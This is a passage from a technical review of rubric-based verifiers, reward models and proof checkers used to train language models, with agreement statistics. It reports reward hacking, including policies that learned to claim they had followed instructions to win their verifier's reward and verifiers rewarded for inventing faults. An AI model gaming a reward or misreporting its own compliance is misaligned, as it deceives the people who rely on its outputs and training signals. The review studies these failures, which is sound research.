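Xie and colleagues then used the 1.7-billion-parameter probe to reward a 4-billion-parameter policy. For this run, they trained the probe on only 3,766 labels. The policy's score on the science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643. An otherwise identical run with a prompted 8-billion-parameter model as the judge reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

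GPT-4o scored both policies on 100 questions held out from training. It had also labelled the probe's training data, so a policy that learned to score well with the probe had partly learned to score well with GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter judge was not trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the comparison favours the probe. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the larger judge). The result suggests only that a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels can train a policy about as well as a slower judge, when GPT-4o does the scoring.

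Two other tests depend less on GPT-4o. Members of the team compared answers from the original and the probe-trained policy without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained policy in 72 of 100 cases and the original in 6. Training also raised the policy's score from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. These results confirm that the policy improved, but they don't show that the probe was a better trainer than the 8-billion-parameter judge, because neither test included the policy trained by that judge.

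A more accurate probe did not always train a better policy. The probe on the 8-billion model had the highest macro-F1 in the table, 0.864, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of responses from late in that run and found that the probe had given every response a reward above 0.95. Their training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from when those rewards are nearly equal.

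### A teacher that works without the answer

A developer who can't afford human verdicts may still be able to check the teacher model's verdicts against large public datasets that record which of two responses people preferred. If the teacher's verdicts favour the other response, the teacher has probably made a mistake.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, used 41,388 such pairs to train ReVeR, which consists of a rubric generator and a judge with 4 billion parameters each. The teacher was a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

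The teacher first wrote a rubric from the instruction alone. It then judged the two responses in separate sessions, so that neither response could affect the verdicts on the other. Its input never included the preference label. Liu and Wang then compared the two total scores and kept a pair only if the preferred response had scored strictly higher. This left 30,310 pairs (73.2%), each with two judging records.

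Liu and Wang call the method label-blind because the teacher isn't told which response won. Every training example therefore relies only on information the student will also have. A teacher that knew the winner could justify that result with reasoning that may have little to do with how one would reach the verdict from the response. The student won't know the winner when it is in use, so it could not reproduce such reasoning.

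ReVeR also writes and runs a short Python program when a criterion requires counting, such as counting words or uses of a forbidden term, and bases its verdict on the output. One test prompt asked for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. The preferred response had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a reward model that compares two responses by reading them, had the same criterion in its rubric but chose the response with 13 every time.

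### How ReVeR adds up its verdicts

ReVeR's rubrics contain hard rules, which a response meets or fails, and principles, which receive a whole-number score from 0 to 100 for quality. The total score is

$$S = n + \frac{\bar{q}}{101}$$

where $n$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets and $\bar{q}$ is its average quality score on the principles. Because $\bar{q}$ is at most 100, the fraction always stays below 1.

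A response that meets three hard rules with an average quality of 20 scores 3 + 20/101 = 3.198. One that meets two hard rules with a perfect quality of 100 scores 2 + 100/101 = 2.990. The first scores higher because quality adds less than one point, which can't make up for a missed rule.

This order of priority suits instructions such as a word limit, but it means that an error on a hard rule changes the score a lot. One false accept would raise the polished response from 2.990 to 3.990 and put it well ahead. Running code is therefore most useful for hard rules, although it helps only with those that can be checked by counting.

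### What the filter lets through

The filter tests only whether the preferred response scores higher, so a pair can pass even when some verdicts are wrong. Suppose the preferred response meets all three hard rules in a rubric and the other response meets one. If the teacher wrongly decides that the preferred response breaks a rule, that response still scores higher, at about 2 to 1, so the pair passes and the student learns from the wrong verdict.

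The filter can also remove correct verdicts. People sometimes prefer a response that breaks a rule, perhaps because it is clearer or more helpful. A teacher that correctly marks the broken rule will then rank the pair the other way, and the filter will drop the example. Of the 11,078 pairs that Liu and Wang dropped, the teacher reversed the human preference in 74.2% and scored a tie in 19.5%. They don't report how many of the reversals were the teacher's mistakes.

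Failed programs are another likely source of false labels. In 17.2% of the teacher's judging records, a program crashed or ran out of time. The teacher could run only one program per response, so after a failure it had to finish judging by reading, and it was instructed to mark a required property as "not met" if the evidence was insufficient. These records stayed in the training data as long as the preferred response still ranked higher. The finished judge can run up to three programs, so it can try to fix one that fails.

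*Think-with-Rubrics* filtered its training data in a similar way. Its teacher, Qwen3-32B, judged both responses in pairs from OpenRubrics, and the 8-billion-parameter verifier trained only on verdicts that agreed with the recorded preference. Training raised the verifier's accuracy on 1,500 held-out pairs from 86.3% to 93.2%.

That figure probably measures ranking too, because OpenRubrics has no labels for single criteria. Its pairs are also unusually easy to rank. According to Liu and Wang, a model wrote the OpenRubrics criteria by looking for what set the preferred response apart from the rejected one. A verifier could rank such pairs well and still be much less accurate on a criterion that an expert wrote before seeing any response.

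### Ranking well and training well

Liu and Wang tested ReVeR on 11 sets of response pairs. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, averaged 57.0% for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 68.1% after distillation. The teacher averaged 71.7%, so the student closed about three quarters of the gap. On two of the four instruction-following sets, the student came within a point of the teacher, and on the other two it trailed by about two and six points. It remained about ten points behind on the knowledge and reasoning questions of JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. The student learned much of the teacher's way of checking a response, but less of its ability to judge whether a claim or argument is right.

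They also trained the rubric generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to prefer the right response. This raised the average to 69.1%. Then they used both versions of ReVeR, and two reward models that compare responses in pairs, to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Policy's average score | Policy's strict IFEval score |
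|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 53.9 | 72.1 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 63.9 | 55.1 | 75.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 66.3 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| ReVeR, distilled | 68.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| ReVeR, with further generator training | 69.1 | 57.4 | 76.0 |

Rubric-ARM ranked responses more accurately than Rubric-RM, but the policy trained with it ended up worse than the original. Its score on IFEval, where a program checks each rule, dropped by almost nine points. Much like Meta's policy, it had begun to endorse its own responses, and 56 of 541 included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. A benchmark of fixed response pairs can't reveal this weakness, because its authors collect the pairs before any policy has adapted to the reward model.

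The two versions of ReVeR show a smaller mismatch. The more accurate version produced the better policy with GRPO, but the less accurate one produced a slightly better policy, 57.9 to 57.4, with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so such small differences may be due to chance.

The further training that raised preference accuracy also made the generated criteria less like those of experts. On instruction-following prompts, the F1 score for matching expert criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Ties earned the generator no reward, so it learned to write fewer hard rules and more graded principles, which seldom produce a tie. The criteria it stopped writing included plain requirements from the prompt, such as answering entirely in Spanish.

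### Learning to distrust a rubric

ReVeR and *Think-with-Rubrics* both train a verifier to apply whatever rubric it receives. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a verifier to first decide whether the rubric is any good. This verifier chooses between two responses rather than judging each criterion, but it is relevant here because it gets its training labels without a stronger teacher.

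For each pair, the untrained model writes 16 rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara then measure how each rubric changes the model's own preference, using the margin

$$m(r) = \log P(\text{preferred response} \mid r) - \log P(\text{other response} \mid r)$$

A positive margin means the model favours the response the dataset marks as better. If $m_0$ is the margin without a rubric, a rubric is helpful when $m(r) > \max(0, m_0)$ and misleading when $m(r) < \min(0, m_0)$. For example, if $m_0 = 0.5$, a rubric that raises the margin to 1.2 is helpful and one that lowers it to −0.4 is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 0.3 is neither, because the model still favours the better response, but by a smaller margin.

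For each pair of responses, the verifier trains on the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one. It labels the rubric as helpful or misleading, then chooses a response, and earns a reward for each correct answer. After training, if it labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair without a rubric.

The training made the verifier much less sensitive to poor rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara tested versions built on Qwen3-8B on 300 difficult pairs, with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated as good or poor. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary trained judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Leaving the misleading rubrics out of training hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. A version built on a weaker model sometimes rejected good rubrics, and did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most of the rubrics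 were good.

The labels have a weakness similar to that of ReVeR's filter. If the model misreads a sound rubric, it can shift towards the wrong response, and the method then labels the rubric misleading. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to discard criteria that are hard for it to apply. That could be a reasonable precaution with machine-written rubrics, but it would be a fault in a verifier meant to apply a doctor's safety criteria.

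### What the student inherits

Testing a student model against its teacher's labels can't show whether it repeats the teacher's mistakes, so it can't show how often the student agrees with people. On PointRubric, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe matches GPT-4o on 87.5% of the weighted verdicts, and GPT-4o matches the human auditors on 90.9%. If both figures hold for the same decisions, the probe could agree with people on as little as 78.4% of them, if it repeats all of GPT-4o's errors and adds its own, or as much as 96.6%, if it corrects every error GPT-4o makes.

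A student trained on thousands of labels can average out many of its teacher's random mistakes, but it will learn the consistent ones, such as being too lenient about completeness. In the audit by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o's disagreements with people clustered in the soft criteria, which suggests that at least some of them are consistent errors.

When Liu and Wang had the distilled version of ReVeR judge each response five times and averaged the scores, its preference accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.5%, above the 71.7% that the teacher achieved with a single judgement. The teacher's accuracy therefore isn't a strict limit on the student's. But averaging reduces only random error, so any bias shared by all five judgements remains.

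Many labels also depend on the choice of teacher. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample of responses that GPT-4o had already labelled, and the two models agreed on 85.3% of the verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 0.853. On about one criterion in seven, the two would therefore teach a student opposite answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe, at 0.835, agrees with GPT-4o almost as well as GPT-5 does. This is probably because the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels and learned to reproduce them, not because so small a model judges science nearly as well as GPT-5.

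The human preferences in ReVeR's filter bring in some outside evidence, but not all of the filter's preferences came from people. It kept 67.9% of the pairs from HelpSteer3, where people chose the better response, and 83.1% of the pairs from UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from AI feedback. The two sets of pairs may simply differ in difficulty, but we would also expect this gap if the teacher shared some biases with the model that labelled UltraFeedback. In that case, the filter would let their shared errors into the training data.

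Determining how much a student model has inherited from its teacher requires labels from outside the chain of models. Peng and colleagues paid about $5 per verdict, and at that price 600 human verdicts would cost about $3,000.

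## Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Comparing a verifier's verdicts with human labels shows how often the verdicts are right, but not whether the reasons for them are sound. A verifier that is rewarded for matching a score can be rewarded even when it describes a fault that the response doesn't have.

Take the claim that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$, and a flawed proof of it in three steps:

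1. $n^3 - n$ equals $(n-1)n(n+1)$, the product of three consecutive numbers.
2. At least one of the three is even, so the product is divisible by 2.
3. The product is divisible by 3 when $n$ is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it is always divisible by 3, and therefore by 6.

A proof claims in step 3 that a rule holds for every number but supports it with only four examples, so an expert gives the proof 0. A verifier also gives it 0, but says the error is in the factorisation in step 1, which is correct. Since the scores match, training rewards the verifier in full and makes it more likely to invent such errors again. A model that used this explanation to repair the proof would rewrite step 1 and leave the error in step 3.

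### What verdict-only training does to reasons

Judges that choose between two responses often give unsound reasons for correct choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared judges' reasons with reference explanations of why one response was better. On the human preferences in HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons for 40.0% of its correct choices. Training that rewarded only the choice raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised the share of unsound reasons to 46.9%. Gemini 3 Pro compiled the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them, so some "unsound" reasons may be good ones that Gemini left out. Such omissions wouldn't easily explain why the share rose with training.

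*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's reasons with reasons that people had written. Rewarding only the judge's choice lowered the match from 0.25 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that the judge finds every human reason. Rewarding both the choice and the reasons raised it to 0.37.

In one example, o3-mini, the judge for AdvancedIF, compared two sets of advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. It picked the right set but credited it for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, without checking the lengths. Meta's policy model exploited a similar weakness in its verifier by praising its own responses.

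A crude rule can match many labels without any reasoning. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) marked a proof as correct only if the text contained a row of three hyphens and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule matched 65% of the human labels in one test set, more than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because models often fail at geometry and the strongest proof writers in the set used hyphens to separate sections.

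Unsound reasons can matter even when a developer uses only the verdicts. Lai and colleagues trained policies with several judges and found that a judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with the resulting policy's average score. When they counted only correct choices with sound reasons, the correlation was 0.95. The gap is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because the study had only a handful of judges, most of them versions of the same two models.

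### DeepSeek's proof verifier

The Chinese developer DeepSeek designed a training method to deal with invented faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which works without a model solution. It scores every proof on the same short rubric: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap. The verifier writes an analysis of the proof's faults before it gives the score.

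For training, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from a website for mathematics competitions. One of its existing models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample. Shao and colleagues don't report how many proofs the mathematicians scored. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's. If the expert gave 0, a score of 0.5 earns half the reward and a score of 1 earns nothing. A second term, $R_{\text{format}}$, requires the analysis to follow a set layout. Neither term depends on whether the analysis is true, so the invented factorisation error would earn full reward.

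DeepSeek therefore had experts mark the verifier's analyses as well. They gave each analysis 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether its faults existed and justified its score. DeepSeek trained another model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict these marks, and then continued the verifier's training with a combined reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's mark. The table shows the reward for four possible analyses of the flawed proof above, assuming the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

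| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 relies on examples | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The factorisation is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these faults | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the terms means a good explanation can't make up for a wrong score, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues also multiplied their two rewards. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge's choices stopped following from its own reasons.

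The meta-verifier gives full marks to the analysis that finds no faults because DeepSeek's instructions require it to pass any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. The meta-verifier therefore penalises invented faults but not missed ones. In the table, only the expert's score stops the verifier from earning a reward for missing the error.

DeepSeek used the finished verifier to train a model that writes proofs. Each response had to include a proof and an assessment of that proof, weighted 0.76 and 0.24 in the reward. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the assessment was accurate and nothing if the assessment called it perfect. This reverses the incentive that led Meta's policy to praise itself, provided the verifier scores the proof as worthless.

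### Labels without people

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. DeepSeek turned to an automatic procedure for labelling new proofs:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
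4. If no reported fault is valid, the label is 1. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. It works because confirming a fault is easier than finding one. For the proof about $n^3 - n$, only a few analyses would need to notice that step 3 relies on examples, and the meta-verifier could then confirm the fault.

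If every analysis misses a faulty step, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept such steps. The meta-verifier can't prevent this, because it reviews only the faults that an analysis reports. Writing more analyses helps if the verifier missed the fault by chance, but not if it always overlooks that kind of fault. Shao and colleagues state that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

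### Who checked the analyses

Shao and colleagues report that adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But these quality figures came from the meta-verifier, whose marks had also been part of the training reward. We would expect those marks to rise whether the analyses became more truthful or the verifier just learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier marks highly. Testing on held-out proofs rules out simple memorisation of the training examples, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

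DeepSeek could have separated them by asking experts to mark the verifier's analyses from before and after the change, without telling them which was which. Its experts had already marked such analyses to train the meta-verifier, but Shao and colleagues report no such comparison.

Experts did check the proofs that the full system ranked highest in three competitions. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from China's 2024 olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed 64 separate checks. Shao and colleagues don't say whether the experts were independent of DeepSeek, and they call the graders for another benchmark "our experts".

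These strong results suggest that few bad proofs passed the final selection. However, the experts graded only the winning proofs, not the verifier's criticisms or the proofs it had rejected. If the verifier often invented faults, the system would waste computation on needless revisions but could still arrive at a correct proof.

### Scoring the reasons against expert notes

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. For each invalid proof, experts identified the first fatal error, noted any smaller errors before it, and explained what was wrong. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then compared each verifier's analysis with these notes.

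A wrong verdict earns 0. A correct rejection earns 1 if the verifier finds all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, counting reasons | Balanced F1, counting reasons |
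|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1 of the 11 models and settings tested. Its score of 55.8 on the invalid proofs includes partial credit. It rejected 70.6% of them and earned an average of 0.79 per rejection. Since a rejection that misses the fatal error still earns 0.5, the model could have missed that error in as many as 42% of its correct rejections. This scoring is generous to verifiers with bad reasons, since one that rejected every proof for invented reasons would still score 50 on the invalid ones.

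The high acceptance rate of gpt-oss-120b is less impressive because the model also accepted 61% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 was more often too strict. Kong and colleagues examined 95 of its rejections of valid proofs and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real error. All these rates come from unusually hard cases, since Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model had given conflicting verdicts across repeated runs.

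Although gpt-oss-120b was a poor verifier, it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time when grading other models' analyses. For that task it was given the experts' notes, so it only had to compare two explanations. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had to decide whether each reported fault was real without such notes.

Kong and colleagues also trained two versions of a verifier, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other for its reasons too. On 94 held-out proofs, the version rewarded for reasons rejected more of the invalid proofs (72.1% versus 67.3%) and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. This is better evidence for rewarding reasons than DeepSeek's rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because the test compared the verdicts with those of experts. But the five-point gap amounts to only a few of the 94 proofs.

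### Rejecting a proof on one objection

A verifier that often misses errors may still find them if it checks the same proof many times. Suppose it notices a certain flaw in 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight finds the flaw is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

A majority vote would make things worse, because five or more of the eight attempts would find the flaw only about 6% of the time. Rejecting a proof after a single objection catches far more flaws, but it also gives the verifier eight chances to object to a valid proof. If each attempt wrongly objects 5% of the time, only about 66% of valid proofs will pass all eight.

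Huang, Tang and colleagues tested this rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2026). In their most efficient version, a model checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

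Some of those apparent false rejects were the graders' mistakes. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and the graders had accepted. Nine had serious errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and only two of the rejections were baseless. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless. The rule therefore suits a verifier that misses some errors but seldom reports errors that aren't there.

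*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system NVIDIA entered in the 2026 IMO. Two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. The paper compares this strict rule with looser ones on 300 proofs from practice problems. A jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) provided the reference labels.

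| Full-mark judgements required | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The sample contained many difficult proofs with high scores, so these rates aren't typical of all proofs. NVIDIA could tolerate so many false rejects because a rejected proof could still be revised or submitted, while a false accept would have ended the search with a wrong proof. The same rule would make a poor training reward, because the policy would get no reward for about four in five correct proofs like these.

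Repeated checks don't help with an error that the verifier always misses. One of the 25 proofs that the system accepted in this test relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its result. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged it eight times and given it full marks all 24 times.

### Where the checking can end

The meta-verifier is also a learned model, so someone has to check its marks too. Another model added to do this would itself need checking. During the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's own verifier estimated that its system had earned about 32 of 42 points, and the jury of outside models later gave a similar estimate. The official graders awarded 30. Moshkov and colleagues found that the verifier and the jury had both given too much credit to the same two solutions.

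The chain can end only with a check that doesn't depend on another learned model. For mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can provide one. It is an ordinary program that checks every inference in a proof written in a formal language.

Engineers can also prove that a checking program is correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes such a checker for proofs that a logical formula has no solution, with this guarantee:

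$$\text{accepted} \Rightarrow \exists f.\ \text{parse}(b) = \text{Some } f \land \neg\text{sat}(f)$$

If the program accepts a proof, the input file $b$ contains a formula $f$ that no choice of true and false values can satisfy. A user still has to trust the description of the file format and the tools that checked this guarantee, but not the solver that produced the proof.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, point out that even with formal checking, a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. A program could compare the two only if someone first translated the question into formal language, and that translation would need the same check.

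Kallel and El Louadi's main example is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, which OpenAI published with a Lean proof in August 2026. A critic argued that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property that the conjecture requires, and four weeks later the dispute was still open. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the formal statement includes this property in its standard form, so Lean had already checked that point. A specialist still has to confirm that the statement's 22 locally written definitions have their usual meanings. The statement is only 223 lines long, but few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to judge it. OpenAI's records list only a review by an AI agent.

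Most rubric criteria have no formal version. Lean can't determine whether a paragraph describes a hike well or whether medical advice is suitably cautious, so people have to make the final check on such criteria. People make mistakes too, as shown by the errors GPT-5 found in graded proofs, and their time is limited.

It therefore matters which proofs the experts see. DeepSeek's procedure can send a proof to experts when the evidence for a reported fault is mixed, but a proof in which no analysis finds a fault goes straight into the training data with a label of 1, even if it contains an error that the verifier always misses. Experts could estimate how common such errors are by marking a random sample of the proofs in which no fault was found.

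## Measuring agreement with human graders

When experts mark a sample of responses, each criterion in the sample gets two verdicts, one from a person and one from the verifier. Comparing them gives four counts:

- true positives (TP), the criteria that both mark as met
- true negatives (TN), the criteria that both mark as not met
- false positives (FP), the verifier's false accepts
- false negatives (FN), the verifier's false rejects

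The usual measures of agreement combine these counts in different ways, so a verifier can look good on one measure and useless on another.

Suppose a sample has 100 criteria and the responses meet 80 of them. One verifier always answers "met". A second accepts 95% of the met criteria and rejects 60% of the unmet ones.

| Verifier | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
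| Selective | 76 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the human graders', (TP + TN)/100. The first verifier scores 80% and the second 88%, a gap of only eight points, even though the first ignores the response.

*Balanced accuracy* averages two rates. Sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it rejects:

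$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first verifier scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss. The second scores (95% + 60%)/2 = 77.5%.

In terms of the four counts, the *F1 scores* for the two verdicts are

$$F1_{\text{met}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F1_{\text{not met}} = \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}$$

The two verifiers again look similar on "met", where they score 0.89 and 0.93, but on "not met" they score 0 and 0.67. *Macro-F1*, the average of each verifier's two scores, is 0.44 for the first and 0.80 for the second. HealthBench uses macro-F1 to validate its grader, and *ClinConsensus* follows its example.

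*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same share of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. The selective verifier returns "met" 84 times, so $p_e$ is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704) = 0.59. For the verifier that always returns "met", $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.80, so kappa is 0.

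| Measure | Always "met" | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

### Choosing a measure

Most of these numbers depend on the test set as well as the verifier. The next table holds the selective verifier's sensitivity at 95% and specificity at 60%, and varies only the share of criteria that the responses meet.

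| Share of criteria met | Accuracy | F1 for "met" | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 77.5% |
| 80% | 88.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 77.5% |
| 95% | 93.3% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 77.5% |

As the responses get better, accuracy rises by almost 16 points and kappa rises and then falls, even though the verifier stays the same. Accuracy or macro-F1 scores from two papers that used different test sets therefore can't show which verifier is better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose judges, partly for this reason.

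Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how far to trust a particular verdict. When responses meet 80% of the criteria, the selective verifier returns 16 "not met" verdicts per 100, and 12 of those (75%) are right. When responses meet 95%, only about 39% of its "not met" verdicts are right. A developer who sends every rejected response back for revision needs to know this rate. Publishing the four counts solves the problem, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

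Kappa is the most disputed measure. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that summarise medical evidence, warns that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most criteria are met. It therefore also reports macro-F1 and Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the two graders' average share of "met" verdicts. In the example with 80 met criteria, the verifier that always says "met" has $\pi = 0.9$, so its chance agreement is 0.18 and its AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.76. The selective verifier has an AC1 of 0.83. AC1 avoids kappa's low values in such cases, but it gives a high score even to a verifier that does not distinguish met criteria from unmet ones.

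A kappa near zero can also reflect a real problem. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had two physicians review each rewritten criterion. The physicians agreed on 93.7% of 1,020 criteria, yet kappa was close to zero. They attribute this to the large share of approvals and take the high agreement as a sign that the criteria were good. Most criteria did pass, but the reviewers' 68 objections were spread over 65 criteria, so two reviewers hardly ever objected to the same one. The low kappa therefore shows that a second reviewer would seldom confirm the first one's objection.

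A judge's overall accuracy can hide a similar weakness. In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash classified response length correctly 81% of the time. It caught 70% of responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A policy trained with this judge's rewards could grow wordier with little penalty.

### Graded criteria

Kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which makes sense for yes-or-no verdicts but not for a scale. Suppose a criterion about formatted headers has three levels: none, partial and full. If the human grader chose "full", a judge's verdict of "partial" is a smaller mistake than a verdict of "none".

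*Quadratic-weighted kappa* takes this into account. On a scale with $k$ levels, a disagreement between levels $i$ and $j$ costs

$$w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}, \qquad \kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the observed share of cases with that pair of ratings and $E_{ij}$ is the share that chance would give. With three levels, a one-step error costs 1/4 and a two-step error costs 1.

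Here is an example with 100 responses, judged by a model that favours the ends of the scale.

| Human rating | Judge: none | Judge: partial | Judge: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Partial | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Full | 0 | 6 | 24 |

The ratings match on 64 of the 100 responses, which gives an ordinary kappa of 0.46. The other 36 are all one step apart, and each adds a penalty of 1/4, so the total penalty is 36 × 1/4 = 9. The total penalty expected by chance is 33, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 9/33 = 0.73.

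Gemini 3 Flash showed much the same pattern on the graded criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, where its near misses tended towards the ends of the scale. Its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.719 on naturalness, and its ordinary kappa was 0.642 on the yes-or-no criterion for factual accuracy. The higher figure doesn't show that it judged naturalness better, because weighted kappa penalises near misses only lightly, while ordinary kappa counts every disagreement in full. A high weighted kappa would also give little assurance if a developer later set a pass mark on the scale, since a one-step error can move a response across it.

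### From one verdict to a whole rubric

All of these measures describe single verdicts, but a policy's reward depends on a whole rubric. If a verifier is right on 90% of criteria and its errors are independent, the chance that all seven verdicts in a rubric are right is

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

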